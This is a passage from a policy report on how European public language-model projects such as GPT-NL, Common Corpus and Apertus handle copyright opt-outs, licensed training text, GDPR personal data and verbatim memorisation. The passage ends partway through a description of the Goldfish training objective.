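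In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which protocols AI developers should have to respect. It plans to publish an agreed list and review it at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. By October 2026 it had not published the list. Several of the developers whom Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed want clearer rules, and one of them argued that following a set procedure would itself show good faith.

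The Commission has also looked into a central registry of opt-outs, which would identify works by a digital fingerprint of their content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an EU study found that such technology could recognise a work even after someone shared, reformatted or renamed it. A registry could therefore catch the blog's copy of the New York Times article, which no robots.txt filter can. But it would require comparing trillions of tokens with a very large database, and small public projects would need someone else to pay for that.

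In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a shared opt-out from AI training, as Cooper (2026) describes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal. The companies have moved faster than the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet and has been working on the wider problem for nearly two years.

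Site owners will express the new opt-out through robots.txt, but the companies are handling it differently, according to *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026). At Google, it will also stop the Gemini chatbot from using a site's pages to support its answers (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft currently accepts two older tags as an AI opt-out, but sites that rely on them will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

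For projects that train on old archives, the shared signal would be clearly better than inferring an owner's wishes from a rule about GPTBot. A team could check each site for one statement about training and apply it to every page from that site, whatever the page's age.

But the signal governs how companies use content, not whether their bots may crawl it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. Common Crawl could therefore obey a site's crawling rules and still collect pages whose owner has refused AI training. OpenEuroLLM and Soofi could then no longer rely on Common Crawl to leave such pages out, and they or their data suppliers would have to check for the signal themselves.

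## Can a model be trained only on open or licensed text?

An opt-out filter keeps text unless its owner has objected. A few projects follow a stricter rule and train only on text that is out of copyright, openly licensed, or supplied under a contract with its owner. The law does not require this. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls the Dutch project's version of the rule "a deliberate design choice" and says it is closer to what many rights holders want the law to be.

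Training only on open or licensed text produces working models. GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters, and researchers in North America have trained 7-billion-parameter models on openly licensed English text alone. The harder questions are whether there is enough open text, especially in smaller languages, and how much worse the models are without other text.

### The main collections

The largest collection is Common Corpus, built by the French company Pleias. It contains just under 2 trillion tokens, according to Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025, *Common Corpus*). About 407 billion come from government, legal and financial documents, and 283 billion are computer code. The rest includes old books and newspapers, open-access science, Wikipedia, and transcripts of about 2 million YouTube videos. To check the rights to old works, the team either relied on the libraries that had digitised them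 or looked at the author's dates and the work's age. For scientific papers, it mostly used the licences recorded in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

The Common Pile is about as large in terabytes but mainly English. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) gathered it from 30 sources, including American patents and court decisions, British parliamentary debates, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

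GPT-NL's developers have also published the open part of their training data. It contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of other languages, mostly German and Danish (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*). Similar collections for single languages include German Commons and Danish Dynaword.

| Collection | Size | Languages | Wikipedia | Financial and computing support |
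|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Many, nine of them with at least 10 billion tokens | Included | A private company, with help from the French state and others |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | Mainly English | Included | Mozilla Foundation, a venture capital firm, and Canadian and US public bodies |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 524 billion tokens | Dutch, English, German, Danish | Excluded | Dutch economic affairs ministry |

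Only the Dutch collection is clearly publicly funded. Common Corpus received support from LANGU:IA, a French government start-up backed by the culture ministry, and from the body that runs France's public supercomputers. Commercial cloud companies also supported it.

Open text is scarce in most languages, and much of it is old. According to van Oort and colleagues, Common Corpus has around 8 billion tokens of Dutch, mostly from works about 140 years old. The GPT-NL team collected over four times as much, largely by asking Dutch public bodies and archives for it. That is still much less than the 100 billion translated words that OpenEuroLLM added for each of its less-resourced languages.

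The Dutch text is also largely official. Municipal council papers make up 39% of it, and other government documents, parliamentary records and court rulings bring the total to nearly two-thirds. Court rulings repeat the same headings and stock phrases, and some government documents appear more than once because the team did not remove duplicates between collections. The archives contribute letters, books and newspapers at least 100 years old, some with offensive content that the team kept for its historical value. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public corpus contains little recent information about the world.

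### Checking the licences

An open licence is valid only if the person who granted it held the copyright. Kandpal and colleagues call it "licence laundering" when someone other than the copyright holder reposts a work under an open licence. To limit this risk, they used only sources where they were confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder. They rejected OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, the collection of transcripts that Common Corpus uses. Instead, they selected over 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed videos and transcribed 1.1 million of those videos.

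GPT-NL took both of the rejected sources from Common Corpus. YouTube transcripts, translated into Dutch, supply 6.2 billion tokens, or 17% of the public Dutch text. OpenAlex papers supply 48 billion tokens, nearly a quarter of the English text. Kandpal and colleagues do not estimate how many of these items have a false licence, and the number may be small. But GPT-NL, which is known for asking permission, relies quite heavily on sources that another careful team would not trust.

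GPT-NL was much stricter with web pages. A page may carry a Creative Commons mark that applies only to a photograph or a set of icons. Together with the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven, a Belgian university, the team built a tool called C5, which looks for licence marks in Common Crawl pages and records where on the page each one appears. In seven crawls it found about 2.8 million Dutch pages, containing 2.8 billion tokens. The GPT-NL team then filtered them in three steps:

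1. It removed sites unless their pages were marked as public domain, CC0 (which waives the owner's rights) or CC BY (which allows any use with attribution).
2. It kept only pages with the mark in the header or footer, where it is more likely to cover the whole site.
3. It checked the licences of the largest sites by hand, going down to those with 250,000 words, and dropped every site it had not verified.

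Only 37 million words remained, between 1% and 2% of the Dutch text that C5 had found. Not all of the removed text had false licences, because the first step removes pages with genuine but more restrictive licences and the third removes small sites that nobody checked. After filtering, the open web supplied about 0.1% of the public Dutch text. Kandpal and colleagues also found false matches in English, and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

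### Why GPT-NL left out Wikipedia

Nearly every language model trains on Wikipedia, which is well edited, covers most subjects and has an open licence. But that licence, CC BY-SA, is share-alike, so anyone who adapts the text must release the adaptation on the same terms.

Van Oort and colleagues say a model might legally count as an adaptation of its training text, because training transforms the text into weights and models sometimes memorise passages. If a court agreed, a model trained on Wikipedia would need a share-alike licence. Anyone who received a copy could then pass it on for free, which would make it very hard to charge businesses for GPT-NL. The team treats the question as unresolved and chose to avoid it. For the same reason, it excluded text whose licence forbids adaptations. It also excluded text under non-commercial licences because it wants companies to use the model.

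Common Corpus and the Common Pile both include share-alike text because their developers regard the licence as open. The GPT-NL team's caution about such text is understandable for a model with a paid licence, but the legal risk may be small. Creative Commons licences do not restrict uses that a copyright exception allows. If the EU's text and data mining exceptions cover training, a developer could train on Wikipedia without relying on its licence, and the share-alike condition might never apply. However, the GPT-NL team set out to avoid relying on an exception.

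If a model counts as an adaptation of its training text, the CC BY text that GPT-NL kept would also be a problem, because CC BY requires credit to the author. A developer can list its sources when it publishes a dataset, but Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's answer back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem. A general list of sources published with the model might be enough, but no court appears to have decided this.

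The project's representative told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that the team left out Wikipedia despite a general assumption that nobody would object to its use. Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe the decision as a significant downgrade to the training data. The team partly replaced Wikipedia with 1.3 billion tokens from Wikidata, a linked database of facts that has a CC0 licence.

### Contracts with publishers

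GPT-NL needed text still in copyright to get recent and better-written Dutch. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced a deal with the news agency ANP and NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of private news publishers. The deal gave the model over 20 billion tokens. Van Oort and colleagues put all the licensed Dutch text at about 25 billion tokens, or roughly 40% of the Dutch in the two collections combined. The public can see only a description of this text.

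According to the trade publication Computable, suppliers sign a standard agreement that, among other things, lets them keep ownership of their data. They can then join the Content Board, which TNO set up because it wanted a continuing relationship with suppliers instead of one-off purchases. Some members have little to do with licence fees. The Dutch national library, KB, for example, joined in 2024 and supplied out-of-copyright works in return for a say in the project.

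Each supplier's share of the revenue depends on the volume of its text. If suppliers received €1 million of licence income in a year, a newspaper group that had provided 5% of the licensed training text would get €50,000. As described, the scheme pays no more for a page of investigative reporting than for a page of football results. This keeps the calculation simple but gives suppliers no reason to provide their best work first.

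The payments depend on sales, which had not begun when the publishers signed in 2025 because the model was still in development. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* raises the question of whether the contributors will be paid. In TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the project's second progress report, the team planned a wider release for the second half of the year, after trials with five to ten organisations. Licence income is also supposed to fund further development, and the initial budget was only €13.5 million. The publishers have in effect invested their archives in the first product of a public research project, and they own no shares in the project.

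A supplier can't fully take its text back either. The team first planned to let suppliers leave whenever they liked, but it could not afford to retrain the model for each departure or make every customer switch to the new version. When a supplier leaves, TNO can now either have the developers take measures to keep the supplier's content from reappearing in the model's output, or let the supplier keep receiving payments until a new version replaces the old one. TNO publishes these rules, which are the same for all suppliers.

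Other Dutch institutions are still deciding on what terms to take part. In late 2025 UKB (2025), a partnership of Dutch university libraries, had its copyright working group draw up conditions for training on student theses, dissertations and articles that are not fully open access.

Two other public projects use contracts to supplement web text. One of them, Poland's PLLuM, had a dedicated team to approach publishers. A PLLuM developer told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that people rarely consider "actually going to a publisher and signing a contract". The licensed text was a small share of the total, but the team valued its quality.

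In Slovenia, the GaMS team has mostly obtained text without paying money for it. The Slovenian Press Agency provided its material in exchange for technological support, and some publishers agreed because taking part would look good. The National Library first supplied out-of-copyright works, and an agreement in June 2026 added works in copyright. That agreement rests partly on legal deposit, the law that requires publishers to give the library copies of what they publish. One agreement with a national library may therefore replace hundreds of negotiations, although this one took two years.

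### Text written by other models

A team that is short of text can generate more with an existing language model. But most such models were trained on unlicensed text and may reproduce some of it. It is therefore not settled whether anyone can validly put an open licence on their output, so Kandpal and colleagues excluded model-generated text from the Common Pile.

The GPT-NL team allows synthetic text if the facts in it come from a source the team may use. Wikidata, for example, stores facts in three parts, such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". A script turned each fact into a stiff Dutch sentence, and Microsoft's Phi-4 then rephrased the sentences to make them more varied. A separate translation model put the YouTube transcripts into Dutch. The team ruled out asking a model to write text from memory, such as an encyclopedia article, because nobody could trace where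 the facts came from.

The rule controls the facts in the synthetic text better than the wording. Phi-4's licence allows almost any use of the model but doesn't identify whose writing Microsoft trained it on. The risk of reproducing someone else's wording is probably low for single sentences about royal titles, and a translation model has even less room to add wording of its own. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that GPT-NL used a small amount of synthetic data. That is true of the whole corpus, but rephrased and translated text makes up about a fifth of the public Dutch text.

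Common Corpus has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its scanned books and newspapers contain many misread letters, which Pleias corrects with a tool built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The tool mostly leaves correct words alone, but it can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages. Some passages labelled as nineteenth-century public domain may therefore have been partly written by a Meta model. Even the Common Pile team transcribed its videos with OpenAI's Whisper. Avoiding every tool with unlicensed training data would be hard, and a team that tried would have worse text.

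### What does the restriction cost?

Kandpal and colleagues tested the quality of open text by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each, changing only the dataset. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus, on every test. The comparison puts Common Corpus at a disadvantage, because the tests are in English and much of that collection is not.

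The model trained on the web dataset FineWeb was best on most tests. The Common Pile model did better on two that resemble school and university exams, but was clearly worse on three tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing the most likely next step in an ordinary activity. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their data lack relevant material, noting that personal blogs, hobbies and sport are poorly represented. Dutch council papers presumably have the same gap.

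The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The first trained on 1 trillion tokens and outscored earlier models of the same size and training length, such as the first Llama, on over half the tests. It was especially good at programming. The second trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2.

These results suggest that open English text is about as useful, token for token, as the web text of 2023. But there seems to be much less of it. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team repeated the first model's training data, so some sources appeared up to 16 times in the second model's training. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. Public projects that use web text have far more data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues,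 2026) reports training Soofi S on about 27 trillion tokens, more than 13 times the size of Common Corpus.

Pleias trained two smaller models on Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues conclude that they perform about as well as other models of their size, but the larger model's scores only partly support this.

| Test (guessing scores 50%) | Pleias 1.2B | Google's Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
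| Grammar in many languages (MultiBLiMP) | 79.7% | 79.9% | 69.9% |
| Choosing the ending of a story (XStoryCloze) | 52.6% | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 54.1% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

The Pleias model matches Google's on the grammar test, a good result for a small company using old books and official documents. On the other two tests it does little better than guessing. OLMo does no better on them, but it was trained mainly on English, so it is a weak comparison on multilingual tests.

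There is less evidence for GPT-NL itself. TNO says that it beats older models "such as ChatGPT-3" on some tasks, including summarising, but those models are a weak comparison in 2026. GPT-NL's training data total about 550 billion tokens, including licensed text, which is roughly a seventh of what EuroLLM-22B was trained on. The developers planned for limited data by designing the model to work with documents that the user supplies, such as a case file or a government website, so it needs less general knowledge than a general chatbot.

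### Norway's test of books and newspapers

After organisations representing rights holders complained in late 2023 about the use of their work, Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence on the value of copyrighted text to a model, which could help it design a compensation scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting project, Mímir. The library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, and the rights holders agreed to their use for the study.

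The researchers trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. They trained one on a base dataset of 40 billion words, containing web pages, government reports, code and out-of-copyright works. They trained another for the same number of steps on an extended dataset of 82 billion words, which added books and newspapers controlled by publishers. They made nine more by continuing to train the base model on different selections of the protected text.

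| Text added to the base dataset | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Everything (the extended dataset) | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

Newspapers appear to account for most of the benefit, which supports GPT-NL's decision to put so much effort into the deal with news publishers. But the figures probably overstate what the protected text contributed. The extended dataset is 42 billion words larger than the base dataset, and books and newspapers make up only 26 billion of those words. Much of the other 16 billion is text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the proportions constant. The nine models that continued from the base model also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they were compared with, and none of the 17 models had the extra steps without the extra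 text.

The base dataset already contains ordinary web pages, so the study measures what licensed books and news add for a team that also uses the web, as the PLLuM and GaMS teams do. It does not measure how much a model loses when trained only on open text.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Mistral 7B had already learned from so much text that more may have made little difference. Its training data, which Mistral has not disclosed, may also have included similar books and newspapers. Slovenia's GaMS also adapts an existing model, so the library's collection may improve it less than the Norwegian results for models trained from scratch suggest.

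The result for fiction means that a compensation scheme based on test scores would pay novelists nothing. But the tests mostly covered skills such as answering questions, summarising and translating. The model trained on fiction wrote more varied text than the others, and de la Rosa and colleagues want new tests that cover creative writing and understanding a plot.

The researchers planned to release the base dataset and its models, but not the models trained on protected books and news. They believed existing agreements allowed this release, but after seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements. The team removed about 1 billion words of newspaper text, trained replacement models that performed about as well, and released them under a permissive licence.

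## How is personal data handled, and what GDPR exposure remains?

A publisher can license an article for training, but the licence doesn't cover the rights of the people the article describes. The GDPR protects information about any identifiable living person, even if it is already public. A web crawl contains a lot of this information, in staff directories, court reports, family notices and forum posts about illnesses. Collecting these pages, training on them and publishing the dataset all count as processing. Whoever decides why and how to process the data, known as the controller, needs a legal basis.

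### Which GDPR duties apply?

Nobody can ask everyone on the web for consent, so developers tend to rely on a legal basis called legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how this works for AI at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) sets out a three-step test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
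2. The processing must be necessary, which it isn't if the developer could reach the same goal less intrusively.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB tells authorities to consider which website the data came from, what privacy settings it offered and whether people know their information is online. Using a minister's speech is therefore easier to justify than using a patient's post in a support forum. Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

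*EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* (Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues) reports that organisations welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interest can be a legal basis but had hoped for more practical solutions. The French authority, CNIL, gave more concrete advice in June 2025. It accepts web scraping on this basis if developers define in advance what they will collect, delete irrelevant data and skip sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt. A filter built for copyright opt-outs can therefore also help with data protection.

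Unlike companies, public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR when they carry out their official tasks. Some countries treat state universities as public authorities, so those universities usually need a public-interest task laid down in law as their legal basis. A statute that gives a university a research mission may well cover a model built for researchers, but it is less clear that it covers a general assistant for businesses. Poland's digital affairs ministry would face the same question over PLLuM.

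**Sensitive data.** The GDPR bans processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It may apply to a patient's own blog but not to a colleague's post about the patient's illness. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole set of data if the controller collects sensitive and ordinary items together and can't separate them. A strict reading would apply the ban to almost any web crawl, although the case concerned the tracking of Facebook users.

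The GDPR relaxes some duties for scientific research, but researchers still need a legal basis for processing personal data. Its preamble defines research broadly enough to include technological development. With suitable safeguards, researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer and skip individual notices that would take disproportionate effort. They can also refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. It is uncertain whether building a general-purpose model for commercial use counts as research, as it is under the copyright exception for research. The exemption from erasure also looks weak for web text, because removing one person's pages from trillions of tokens would hardly affect the project.

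In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can use legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. The amendment would also permit sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to exclude it. Developers would have to remove such data when they found it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in the model's output. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that lawmakers have already adopted, and developers can rely on it only once Parliament and the member states have agreed to it.

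The Apertus team works under Swiss data protection law. The GDPR can apply to organisations outside the EU if they process personal data in connection with offering goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU. It is debatable whether training on a Spanish blogger's old posts is connected with offering that blogger a language model. An EU company that deploys Apertus is subject to the GDPR in any case.

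### Is the trained model itself personal data?

The GDPR doesn't apply to a model's weights if the model counts as anonymous. Otherwise, everyone who downloads the model may be storing personal data, and a request for erasure could extend to the weights.

Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because its weights contain only statistical relationships between fragments of text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) did not accept this as a general rule and wants authorities to decide case by case. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and very unlikely that a query would produce such data, even by accident. Authorities must consider every method that the developer or anyone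 else is reasonably likely to use.

This test is probably harder for an open model to pass. The operator of a hosted chatbot can limit queries and watch for attacks, while someone with the weights can try unlimited attacks in private. Training that prevents a model from reproducing long passages of its training data gives only partial protection, because a name and a diagnosis can fit into half a dozen words.

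The Apertus team has not claimed that its model is anonymous. The use policy for the first version, quoted in a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, warns that the training data and the model may contain or generate information about identifiable people. It makes each user an "independent controller" of any such data. Users must also cover the two universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

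If a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys it to have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully, including where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough where the deployment carries more risk. A company can check Apertus much better than Llama, because it can examine Apertus's training data. If a model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use, at least under the GDPR.

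### What does the Apertus filter remove?

The filter uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that describe the shape of a piece of text. An email address, for example, has some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Hernández-Cano and colleagues searched for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) and IBAN bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. Here is an invented example:

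> Marta Keller, a nurse at the Seeblick clinic in Chur, has been off work with multiple sclerosis since March. Write to marta.keller@example.ch, call 081 555 01 23 or donate to CH9300762011623852957.

After filtering, the passage would look like this:

> Marta Keller, a nurse at the Seeblick clinic in Chur, has been off work with multiple sclerosis since March. Write to (email marker), call 081 555 01 23 or donate to (bank account marker).

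The filter makes it harder to spam or defraud the woman in the passage, but it leaves in her name, employer, town and illness. It also leaves in her phone number, which is not one of the three patterns it covers. Because the passage still contains health data about an identifiable person, the GDPR's strictest rules still apply to it.

Names are much harder to find than account numbers because they have no fixed format. "Keller", for example, is both a surname and the German word for a cellar, so a program has to use the context to tell which is meant. The team would have had to run such a program on hundreds of terabytes of text in all of the model's languages, many of which probably have no suitable tool. Deleting every name would also remove facts such as who wrote *Faust* from the training data. A narrower measure, such as leaving out patient forums in the largest languages, would have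 been more practical.

The team didn't apply the filter to mathematics and code, where it often produces false matches. For example, the software version number 10.2.0.1 looks like an IP address. But one of the code datasets includes discussions of software bugs, in which people may paste error logs containing real addresses.

Apertus 1.5 uses the same filter for text. For images and audio, EPFL reports relying on the dataset publishers' own filtering, apart from the opt-out checks. The new data include medical images with descriptions, and voice recordings from volunteers, podcasts and YouTube. Faces and voices can identify people, but a text pattern can't detect them. The Swiss National AI Institute states that it filtered image data for personal information "when applicable", but doesn't explain further.

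The project's publicity suggests that more personal data was removed than actually was. In mid-2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* said, under the heading "Compliant at Scale", that the model "removes PII" (personally identifiable information). By the autumn, the initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* used the heading "Responsible at Scale" and referred to techniques for removing PII. The newer wording is more cautious, but it still does not make clear that names and illnesses remain in the data.

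### How do other public projects compare?

A project's choice of text can affect its GDPR exposure more than its filter does. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so the century-old books and newspapers in Common Corpus raise few problems, but its scientific papers, court documents and YouTube transcripts contain information about living people. To detect personal data, Pleias mainly used Microsoft's Presidio, which it adapted to European phone number formats. Presidio would therefore be more likely than the Apertus filter to catch Marta Keller's phone number.

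GPT-NL avoids most of the risk from forums and personal websites because its public Dutch text is mainly official, and public bodies should already have removed many private details before publishing it. For example, Dutch courts normally take the parties' names out of their rulings. The project therefore depends on these bodies' redaction, and if a town clerk missed a name in a resident's letter of complaint, that name was passed on to the model. The licensed newspaper archives are more difficult because news reports name living people on purpose. The law gives journalists special freedom to do this, but a model developer can't assume that it also covers training.

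OpenEuroLLM has the strictest written condition, because the Commission's call required "properly anonymized" datasets. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the people in them. Replacing email addresses would not be enough, and any large collection of web pages that still contains names would fail this test. Either the Commission meant something looser than the legal term, or it set a condition that a web-trained model can hardly meet.

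### What happened to the Apertus output filter?

People can ask a model's developer to erase their personal data. The developer can easily delete a page from the dataset, but not what the model has learned from it. The Apertus team therefore planned to let users block the information in the model's answers.

According to the original use policy, the team would regularly publish a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received. A hash value is a string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same value, but it is hard to work backwards from the value to the text. The policy doesn't specify what the team would have hashed. If it had used names, the filter might have worked like this:

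1. Marta Keller asks for deletion, and the team adds the hash of her name to the file.
2. A company that runs Apertus downloads the file.
3. Its software hashes each pair of words in the model's answers and blocks any pair that matches.

Hashing would have kept the file from being a readable list of people who wanted to be forgotten, but it protects names only weakly because anyone could hash every name in a phone book and look for matches. The filter would also have missed "M. Keller" and blocked every other Marta Keller. In late 2024, ChatGPT similarly refused to write the fairly common name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

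On *Apertus-70B-2509*, the description page for its first Apertus model, Swiss AI strongly advised users to download and apply a filter every six months, but said that none was available. The page for version 1.5 still has no filter. Swiss AI now aims to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on its training data, and advises users to download new weights every six months instead.

The new plan is better in principle because it covers the model as well as its output, but Apertus 1.5 shows a flaw. EPFL built that version by continuing to train the weights of the first, which had already learned from the original data. If someone requested deletion in October 2025, removing their page from the new training mix would not undo what the model had already learned from it. Further training may weaken the model's memory of the page, but it doesn't guarantee removal. To be sure, the team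 would have to train a new model from scratch without the page.

The timetable is also demanding. Almost eleven months passed between the first Apertus and version 1.5, so a user who checked for an update after six months would have found neither a filter nor new weights. The first six-month deadline under the new promise is in January 2027.

Neither plan can reach every copy. The download page collects email addresses partly so that the team can tell deployers about updates, but people can also get the model elsewhere. For example, andreasmartin's text-only version, *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, contains exact copies of the main weights and had 144 downloads in one month. Its users are asked to accept the same use policy, but a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argued that recipients of a redistributed copy need only follow the Apache licence. Some deployers also use adapted models.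 According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, including those of its migration office. Ticino uses a version with additional training, so it would have to repeat that training on each new release.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about security flaws in open models. Nobody can enforce an output filter on a model that runs on someone else's machine, whereas OpenAI can change a filter on its own servers for all its users at once. Existing methods for making a model unlearn something are unreliable. The robust solution is probably retraining, which is expensive.

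### Does publishing the data invite more claims?

Marta Keller would struggle to prove that a commercial model was trained on the page about her illness, but she or her lawyer could search a published training dataset for her name. Zingg and colleagues argue that this raises the legal risk for developers who publish their data, although they consider the exact legal position unclear. They add that a model used by a government may attract closer scrutiny and more lawsuits. Tramèr, one of those colleagues, also advised the team behind the first Apertus.

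Publishing personal data in a training set also requires a legal basis separate from the one for training, because it discloses the data to the whole world. If the data later has to be erased, the GDPR requires the developer to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that are using it. A developer can reduce this exposure by publishing links and preparation scripts instead of the text, as the Apertus team did for much of its first training set. The team's page for deletion requests directs people to the dataset owners or to the team itself.

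Fines may be less of a threat to public bodies than to companies, because each EU country can decide whether its public authorities have to pay them. Germany mostly exempts its own. But individuals can still claim compensation for harm, and a data protection authority can order a university to delete data.

A secret dataset may contain the same page about Marta Keller as an open one. If holding that page breaks the law, the secret dataset's developer has broken it too, and is only less likely to be caught. The rights to see, correct and erase personal data are of little use to people who don't know who holds it. Openness can also help a developer's legal case, because the EDPB considers the information given to people when it weighs their interests against the developer's.

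This reply is right about fairness but overstates how much publication helps in practice. Few people can search trillions of tokens, and a convenient search tool would also help a stalker or an insurer looking for Marta Keller. The dataset may also keep a copy of a page that disappeared years ago. A developer could avoid some of this harm by searching the data on request for people who prove their identity, instead of offering a public name search.

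The present rules still favor developers who keep their training data secret. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data, and that some developers now publish most of their data instead of all of it. A funder that requires publication is asking a university to accept a legal risk that Meta and Google avoid, so the funder could reasonably offer to share the cost.

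### Do commercial open-weight developers do more?

Commercial developers filter personal data too, and public projects are not clearly stricter. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes filters that remove websites likely to contain large amounts of personal information. These filters might catch a people-search site or a leaked customer list that the Apertus patterns would leave mostly intact. Google says it used automated techniques to remove some personal information from the training data of its open-weight Gemma models. Neither company has published its training data, so it is hard to tell how well these measures work.

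Meta and the Swiss National AI Institute differ more clearly in their use of customers' data. In 2025 Meta began training its AI on public posts by adult users in the EU, who could object through a form. A German consumer group tried to stop it, but a Cologne court refused that May, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The Swiss institute reports using no data from people's interactions with its models or other services.

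Companies can also release a model elsewhere first if European law looks too risky. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a study that found 11% of advanced model releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the United States. A project that a European government funds to serve its own citizens can't release elsewhere first.

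## Can training stop a model from reproducing its sources word for word?

A page that passes the opt-out and personal-data filters goes into the training text, and the model may later reproduce it word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation, and it mostly affects text that appears many times in the data. Even if a copyright exception lets a developer copy a song lyric for training, it may not allow the finished model to contain the lyric or print it for users.

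### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. The weights hold only probabilities, but the court thought this irrelevant because someone could retrieve the lyrics from them.

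The court rejected both text and data mining exceptions, including the one for research. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court reasoned that memorisation serves no mining purpose and leaves a copy in the trained model. Public projects differ over the choice between Articles 3 and 4, but on this view the choice makes no difference to memorised text.

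OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and their outputs, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to IRIS Merlin (2026), a legal newsletter from the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers could comply through output filters, licences or retraining. A university can't enforce a filter on a model that people have downloaded, so it would need licences or a model that had not memorised the text. If the weights count as a copy of a lyric, a German company that downloads them also makes a copy.

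The law is far from settled. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal is still pending. In July 2026 GEMA also won against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development, and that this judgment is not final either. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second win is weak evidence of how higher courts will rule.

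Days before the OpenAI ruling, a London court took a different view, holding that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it did not store them. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts the two decisions. The EU Court of Justice may not resolve the question soon, since Szpunar advised it not to answer the questions about training.

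### How the Goldfish objective works

The Apertus team tried to prevent memorisation during pretraining. It used a method called the Goldfish objective, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*

In ordinary pretraining, a program scores the model's predictions with a number called the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a text of N tokens,

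ordinary loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

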